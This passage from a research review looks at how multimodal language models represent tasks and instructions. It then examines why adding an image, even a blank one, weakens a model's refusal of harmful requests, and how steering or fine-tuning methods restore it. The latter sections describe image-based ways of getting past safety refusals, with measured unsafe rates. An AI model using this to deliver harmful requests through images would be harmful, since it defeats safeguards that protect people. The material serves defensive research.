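A vector can work even if these words make no sense. The currency instruction gave only symbols and the fragment "itos", yet its vector produced the right currency for 22% of the pictures.

The boundaries between phases are less sharp than they look in the graphs. Luo and colleagues compared the probabilities of only three tokens, one each for the input, the task and the answer. A phase begins when one of the three overtakes the other two, even if another token in the vocabulary is far more likely than all of them. Patching gives better evidence that the middle phase matters, because the most effective task vectors came from near the middle of the network in the two adapter-based models, and from somewhat later layers in Mantis-Fuyu.

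A different method gives different boundaries. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained a linear classifier at each layer of LLaVA-1.5 to recognise a dog's breed from the last token's vector. During training, the question was always whether the image showed an animal. They then changed the question slightly and checked at which layers the classifiers failed.

Replacing "show" with "feature" had little effect in layers 1 to 4 but cut accuracy by about 40% at layer 13, after which accuracy recovered. Asking for "1 or 0" instead of "yes or no" lowered accuracy after layer 15. Yu and Lee infer four stages: taking in the image (layers 1–4), combining it with the wording (5–11), deciding (12–15) and formatting the answer (from 16). Qwen2-VL had the same stages in the same order, but used fewer layers for the first stage and more for deciding.

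LLaVA-1.5 also has 32 layers, so its formatting stage starts about where the task phase starts in Idefics2. Both results can be right, because a vector may begin to depend on the answer's format long before the answer becomes its most likely word. But a failing classifier shows only that the vector has changed and doesn't identify the computation that changed it. The largest effect of wording also falls inside the supposed decision stage, so the stage names are only approximate.

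### Grouped by task while the inputs stay apart

Luo and colleagues then compared the task vectors with the embeddings of the examples that produced them. They took both from layer 23 of Idefics2 and plotted them with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a plane. The task vectors grouped by task, and each group mixed vectors from text and image examples. Only the two food tasks overlapped, perhaps because a food's colour and flavour are related. The embeddings of the names and pictures, by contrast, separated by modality. The model therefore represents a task similarly for text and images, although a modality gap remains in the inputs.

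The design of the comparison explains some of this contrast. Every task vector is taken from a colon, which is a text token whether the examples are words or pictures, while the input embeddings are taken from word tokens for text examples and visual tokens for image examples. The colon also follows several answers, which reveal the task, whereas a picture of a strawberry fits the colour task and the flavour task equally well.

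Image examples also have text answers. A model could recognise "Athens" and "Rome" as capitals without using the flags, so the match between image and text examples may partly come from the answers alone. Researchers could test this by pairing the same answers with unrelated pictures. If the task vectors hardly changed, the pictures would have contributed little. Instruction vectors avoid this problem because instructions contain no answers, but instructions also contain no pictures.

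Research on concepts shows that text and images can have separate embeddings and still share directions that affect the output. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate both text and images. They took 100 pairs of texts such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", computed the average difference between the model's vectors for the two texts in a pair, and added it to the image tokens while the model generated a picture. The subtraction cancels anything all the texts have in common, including a constant offset from images.

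In the model UniAR, vectors from text had on average 84% as much effect on images as vectors from images did, and vectors from images had 74% as much effect on text as vectors from text did. Images and sentences were still far apart in the representation space, with happy pictures on average over ten times nearer to sad pictures than to happy sentences. However, a vector for left and right had almost no effect in the other modality. Zeng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models often used separate circuits for the same task in different modalities, so a shared task vector does not imply that the model computes it in the same way from words and from pictures.

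Luo and colleagues say they have no definitive explanation for why the task vectors match, but they mention similar structure in language and perception, or the scale of models and data, as possible causes. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the mechanism as poorly understood even for text alone, and conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

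### Tests on newer models

All three models that Luo and colleagues tested are now old, and later studies have repeated only parts of the work. Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, extracted vectors from image examples in OpenFlamingo and the newer Qwen3-VL-4B. In their task, the model sees a picture of six objects and the name of one, and has to name the object in a particular relation to it, such as the one above it. Four examples show the model which relation to use.

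Instead of copying a whole vector, Fu and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry the relation. They averaged each head's output over prompts with consistent examples, inserted this average into prompts with uninformative examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The sum of the ten most effective heads' averages is the *function vector*:

$$v_t=\sum_{(l,j)\in A_t}\bar a^{\,t}_{l,j}$$

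Here *ā* is the average output of head *j* in layer *l* for relation *t*, and *A<sub>t</sub>* is the set of ten heads. Fu and colleagues added this vector to the last token of a prompt without examples. On objects they had not used to extract the vector, Qwen3-VL was right 23.3% of the time, compared with 21.3% with four examples in the prompt.

Training the vector on 1,000 further examples, with the model frozen, raised accuracy to 72.2%. So Qwen3-VL can do the task much better than it does when given examples in the prompt. But the trained vector contains information that the model did not extract from the prompt, so it is weak evidence of how the model represents examples. Fu and colleagues also combined vectors for simple relations to handle new ones such as "above left". This gave 45.1% accuracy, compared with 28.7% with four examples in the prompt. They did not test whether a vector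 from text works on images, so the central result of Luo and colleagues still needs to be replicated on a model of this generation.

Newer models learn from image examples in an ordinary prompt, but less than from text. In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 sets of shapes and asked for the odd one out. The examples showed whether to judge by colour or by shape, and each problem was written both as a picture and as a sentence.

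| Model | Text, no examples | Text, four examples | Images, no examples | Images, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 38.8% | 88.4% | 45.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 50.0% | 80.5% | 43.6% | 76.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 49.4% | 91.4% | 44.6% | 72.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 50.0% | 89.7% | 48.0% | 78.8% |

In the middle layers, the answer in each image example attended to the odd object in that example's picture, even when the model then got the new problem wrong. The last token of the prompt attended to these examples only in later layers, where the answers' attention to the odd objects had become less stable. Wang and Li conclude that the models work out the task but often fail to apply it to the new picture. Luo and colleagues explain the poor results of prompting in the same way.

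Their attempted fix supports this only weakly. It makes the last token attend to the same regions of the example pictures that the examples' answers attended to. Accuracy rose by at most about one percentage point, so either the fix does not restore the lost information or most of the errors have another cause.

### What an instruction changes in the use of an image

A task vector specifies what to do, but the model still has to select the right details from the visual tokens. When the image comes first, causal attention prevents the visual tokens from attending to the text, so this selection has to happen at the text positions.

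Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, located this selection in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They gave each model an image and a text that supported different answers, with an instruction about which to use. Then they blocked attention between chosen positions, three neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how probability shifted between the two answers.

Blocking the instruction's access to the image or the text pushed the models towards the wrong source. Blocking the answer's direct access to the image or the text made little difference, so most of the relevant information passes through the instruction tokens. The instruction's position near the answer does not fully explain this, because the effect was small when Zhang and colleagues blocked access only for words about format, such as a request for a one-word answer.

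In the deeper layers, the logit lens at the instruction tokens favoured the answer from the requested source in over 95% of cases. The main analysis covers cases that the models answered correctly, so a high figure is partly expected. The instruction tokens and the generated tokens favoured the same source over 90% of the time whether or not the model followed the instruction, which is a more useful result. A few attention heads drive the choice. Blocking 5% of the heads that Zhang and colleagues had identified greatly reduced the models' ability to use the requested source but left their general abilities with images and language intact.

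Which words receive visual information also depends on the question. *From Vision to Language* (2026) finds that when a model has to choose between two descriptions of an image, nouns in those descriptions are consistently among the words most involved in exchanging information with the image.

An instruction placed before the image can change the visual tokens. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, measured how well LLaVA-OneVision's internal image vectors mark out the objects in street scenes. For highways at night, a preceding sentence that gave the time of day and the kind of road raised the score from 63.4 to 68.2. The score was 63.2 with an unrelated sentence and 62.1 with a wrong description. The gains in the other three tests were below one point, so the effect was usually small.

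In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 a question such as "How many shapes are red?" followed by a picture of coloured shapes. A linear classifier could tell from the visual tokens on a shape whether the question was about that shape. Its accuracy rose from chance in the early layers to a peak in the middle or late ones. It stayed at chance when there was no text before the image, or only a description of the shapes.

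To test whether the models use this mark, Song and colleagues computed the average difference between an object's visual tokens when a question refers to the object and when it does not. They then added this vector to the tokens of other objects. In a picture with one green shape, adding the vector to a blue cross made Qwen2.5-VL answer "2" when asked how many green shapes there were. This intervention worked about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for yes-or-no and spatial questions. Vectors from one kind of question mostly worked for the others, but those from spatial questions did not work well for counting. Vectors extracted from simple shapes also worked on photographs.

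In later layers, an instruction to focus on shape also moved each object's visual tokens further along the direction for its own shape, and an instruction about colour did the same for colour. When Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's visual tokens from a given layer onwards, the model became less confident in the right answer, even if the freezing began in the last few layers. But freezing stops every later change to those tokens, so the loss of confidence cannot be attributed to preventing the shifts in shape or colour alone.

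## When the instruction arrives as an image

A task vector recorded from typed examples can control how a model answers a question about a picture. A picture can also supply part of the instruction, either as written words or as the thing a typed question refers to. Developers have mainly used text to train language models to refuse harmful requests, so refusal is a practical test of whether an instruction given partly through a picture has the same effect as a typed one.

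### One neuron for a thing and its name

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in CLIP's image encoder, where a neuron is one number in a layer's output. Some neurons respond to the same subject in very different forms. In OpenAI's account of the work, one responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and Spider-Man, either in costume or drawn. The word enters the image encoder as pixels, just as the pictures do, and CLIP's text encoder plays no part.

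CLIP's training may explain why such neurons exist. A comic cover that shows Spider-Man and one that shows only his name probably have similar captions. The costume and the letters both help match an image to its caption, so the encoder can save capacity by using one neuron for both.

Because images and text share representations, a written label can override the object itself when a model classifies an image. A "finance" neuron in CLIP responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and activating it made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. In the best-known case, CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod.

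The embedding may still represent the apple when the model makes this error. Suppose the picture has a cosine of 0.22 with "apple" and 0.26 with "iPod", and no other class comes close. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the model gives "iPod" a probability of 98%, although the two cosines are nearly equal. A caption that mentions both the apple and the label might score higher than either word, but a list of single class names doesn't include one.

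Not every concept has its own neuron. CLIP can often recognize photos taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and suspect that a direction or a more complex structure encodes the city. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that a language model trained only on text also has multimodal neurons when it is given image inputs. Changing these neurons' values can remove a concept from the model's caption.

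### Written words in newer models

Written labels still override pictures in some recent models. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which seven models received a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" over it and had to name the animal. Six answered "Dog" in all 50 trials, in both English and Chinese. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "Cat" in 12 of its 50 English trials. A simple drawing gives little visual evidence, so the label might override a photograph less often.

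For ordinary questions, the effect of showing the text as an image instead of typing it depends partly on how legible it is. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that large, standard fonts nearly closed the accuracy gap between the two formats. But models may still do worse with images even when they read the words correctly. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) analysed over 4,000 errors and attributes the gap mainly to a change in how models respond. They wrote much shorter answers to text in images and often skipped step-by-step reasoning.

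### How an image weakens refusal

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on plainly harmful typed requests. A judge model rated 1.9% of LLaVA's answers unsafe when the requests came as text alone, 61.5% when each came with a harmless picture, and 56.9% when each came with a blank image. The content of the pictures can therefore explain little of the increase.

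Their explanation is that safety training taught the language model to separate harmful from harmless requests in the region text vectors occupy. Adding an image moves the vector at the last input token, from which the model begins its answer, out of that region, so the learned distinction no longer works properly. In the model's last layer, inputs with and without an image did form clearly separate clusters.

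In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured the direction of this shift. They made a text-only version of each request by replacing its image with a caption, then trained a linear classifier on the text versions to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's middle layers, the classifier was right about 90% of the time on the text versions but only about 60% of the time on the versions with images. When a harmful request included an image, the classifier labelled it harmless roughly 70% of the time, so the images had moved the vectors towards the harmless side.

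But a constant shift cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose harmful typed requests score −1 on a scale of harmlessness and harmless ones score +1, with the boundary at 0. If an image adds 1.5 to every score, both groups land on the harmless side, at 0.5 and 2.5. They are still two units apart, so a new classifier trained on requests with images would separate them perfectly. The classifier Zou and colleagues trained on such requests was right only about 65% of the time. Apparently the last token's vector had lost much of the distinction, or the distinction never reached it from the image.

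Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared 20,531 harmful images with generated captions. When they asked LLaVA-1.6 to describe the harmful content, it responded safely to 33% of the captions but only 0.9% of the images, averaged over seven categories. The language model it was built from responded safely to 34% of the captions. Visual training therefore barely changed how the model responded to harmful text, which counts against the idea that it erased the model's earlier safety training.

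The researchers located the layers where words of apology first become the most probable. In those layers, the cosine between the average image vector and the average caption vector was lower than the cosine between CLIP's embeddings of the same pair. This is weak evidence of a poor match, because cosines from different spaces have different baselines. The researchers also ran a more informative test, in which they added the average caption vector to the image vectors. This made safe responses much more common, especially when done in those same layers. But the addition also gave the model the caption's content, so the image vectors may have lacked information rather than just been in the wrong place.

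*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) compares the vectors associated with refusal for different kinds of input. The vector for inputs that combine modalities had a cosine similarity of 0.73 to 0.86 with the vector for text, but only 45 to 72% of the text vector's length. This suggests that the refusal direction is mostly preserved when modalities are combined, but the signal along it is weaker.

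### Correcting the shift

If an image suppresses refusal by moving the vectors, moving them back should restore it. Liu and colleagues add the difference between a text-only input and the same text with a meaningless image:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(h_{\text{text}}-h_{\text{meaningless image}})$$

where *h* is the last token's vector and α sets the strength. They do this at every layer.

ShiftDC, the method of Zou and colleagues, removes only the part of the shift that lies along a safety direction *s*, which runs from the average harmful text to the average harmless text:

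$$h'=h-\frac{(h-h_{\text{caption}})\cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\,s$$

Xu and colleagues change the training instead. They add a loss term that pulls the average image vector towards the average caption vector at every layer, and give the model a retrieved text related to each image. They use no safety examples with images, though the text collection includes 5,000 harmful texts.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, use pairs of inputs that have the same meaning in text and in other modalities. They average the difference between the two vectors, remove any part that lies along the refusal direction *r*, and subtract the remaining drift *g*:

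$$h'=h-\lambda g,\qquad g\cdot r=0$$

Their full method, ReGap, first tries a weak subtraction. If later layers then move strongly towards refusal, it applies a larger one.

The table shows one result for each method. The benchmarks differ, so the results cannot be used to rank the methods. The typed column gives the rate for text-only versions, if the study reports that rate.

| Method | Model | Unsafe, typed | Unsafe, with image | Unsafe, corrected | Ordinary performance |
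|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9% | 61.5% | 3.2% | ScienceQA: 68.0 → 66.1 |
| Zou and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 69.3% | 39.7% | MM-Vet: 30.5 → 30.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Models built on Mistral-7B | 67% | 99% | 79% | SEED-Bench: 58.8 → 58.7 |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-Omni-30B | – | 83.8% | 48.5% | MMMU-Pro: 50.0 → 50.6 |

The corrected rate for ShiftDC is lower than the typed rate, so the method does more than undo the effect of the image. The formula helps explain this. Taking the dot product of both sides with *s* gives

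$$h'\cdot s=h\cdot s-(h-h_{\text{caption}})\cdot s=h_{\text{caption}}\cdot s$$

At the corrected layer, ShiftDC replaces the position along the safety direction that the model computed from the image with exactly the one it computed from the caption. This correction can be useful, but it does not show that the image vectors already contained the right judgement.

The correction by Liu and colleagues has a similar problem. They estimate the shift partly from harmful requests that the model usually refuses as text but often answers when an image is present. The difference between the vectors for the two cases probably includes refusal itself, so adding it could cause refusals even if the shift were harmless.

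Guo and colleagues' experiment is a better test because their subtraction cannot directly increase the refusal component at the layer where they apply it. The refusal component still rose in later layers, and much more for harmful inputs than for benign ones. This is good evidence that the shift suppresses a response the model can still produce. The benefit varies widely between models, though. On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with images, ReGap lowered the unsafe rate from 76.8% to 14.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, but only from 69.8% to 65.4% in MiniCPM-o-4.5.

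The ordinary scores in the table changed little, but other tests showed larger drops. When Guo and colleagues applied ShiftDC to Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the model's score on an audio benchmark fell from 66.0 to 3.2. They also found that subtracting too much drift harms general ability, presumably because some of the drift is useful information about the input. Zou and colleagues report that ShiftDC raised false alarms by at most 1.6 percentage points, but they tested this on everyday questions, which are unlikely to cause false alarms anyway.

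### Refusal in current models

The blank-image effect seen in LLaVA-1.5 is largely absent from newer models. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a blank image to harmful typed requests in ten models. The refusal rate changed by less than four percentage points in seven of them. The largest drop was 7.4 points, and in one model the rate rose by 10 points.

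The differences were larger when the typed question was neutral and only the image conveyed the harmful intent. The table gives refusal rates for five of the ten models.

| Model | Typed request, no image | Harmful picture, neutral question | Harmful written words in image, neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 93.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
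| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

In all ten models, written words led to more refusals than pictures did. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on how much harmful text the model can read from the image. Reading words in images thus helps these models refuse, although it also makes CLIP mistake an apple labeled "iPod" for an iPod. Some of the difference may be justified, however, because a picture with a neutral question is often more ambiguous than a written request.

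They also searched each model for neurons that cause refusal. For text, they found an average of 88 per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Setting these to their usual values for harmless requests lowered refusal by 9 to 33 points. Changing these text neurons was the only intervention that consistently reduced refusal when images were present. The same search with harmful images found at most nine neurons per model, and changing those had no systematic effect. The models therefore seem to detect harm in images through many weak signals but to refuse largely through the mechanism they use for text.

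Current models still fail often when the risk is apparent only from the typed question and the picture together. In a pilot test reported by Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 98.3% of responses were safe when the harmful cue was in the text, but only 53.3% were safe when it was in the image. They then examined 200 failures of Qwen3-VL-8B, all with harmless-looking typed questions. In 37%, the answer seemed to ignore the risky part of the image. In the other 63%, the model responded to the risky content without raising any safety concern.

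They used LatentLens to find visual tokens with a harmful meaning and measured the model's attention to them. In the layers that drive refusal, these tokens received 3.0% of the attention to the image, whereas harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to the text. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because attention to an image is usually spread over many more tokens. In 63% of failures, the model did respond to the risky content, which also suggests that more attention would not be enough.

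ShiftDC did poorly on these inputs. On one set, where the question and picture are risky only in combination, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe rate from 56.7% to 86.5%. It also cut Gemma-3-12B's score on MME, a general test of visual ability, from 2,111 to 1,479.

Xiao and colleagues instead start with a vector, the average difference between harmful text that the model refuses and risky image-text inputs that it answers. They train the vector to keep its effect on risky inputs and reduce its effect on benign ones, then add it just before the layers that drive refusal. On SIUO, a benchmark of risky combinations, Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe rate fell from 46.7% to 19.8%, while answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%. More refusals alone would not have produced the second result. The score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of ordinary helpfulness, fell from 95.1 to 94.0. The paper reports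 even better results on VLSBench and MM-Vet, but these are weaker evidence because the training used examples from both.

### Whether safety training had too few images

The shift may reflect a lack of harmful images in safety training. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding such examples worked at least as well as correcting the vectors. Liu and colleagues compared their correction with fine-tuning on VLGuard, a set of safety examples with images. Fine-tuning lowered the unsafe rate from 61.5% to 2.0% or 0.2%, depending on the procedure, while the correction lowered it to 3.2%. Fine-tuning also raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 79.2 to about 88, while the correction lowered it to 77.3.

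Fine-tuning on more examples of one modality may not protect the others. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on VLGuard, the unsafe rate fell from 82.1% to 34.1% for images but rose from 65.6% to 72.8% for video. ReGap lowered the rates to 17.1% for images and 34.0% for video, but it had an advantage because its drift vector came from a separate part of the same benchmark.

A lack of examples also doesn't explain why subtracting a vector from a model's activations can restore refusals without changing its weights. The model must already have much of the ability it needs to refuse. But the two explanations are compatible, since training on images may work by moving their vectors to where the text-trained refusal mechanism can use them. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports this by placing inputs on a scale where 0 is the average harmless text and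 1 is the average harmful text. After fine-tuning, harmful requests to locate something in an image moved towards 1, while benign inputs stayed near 0.
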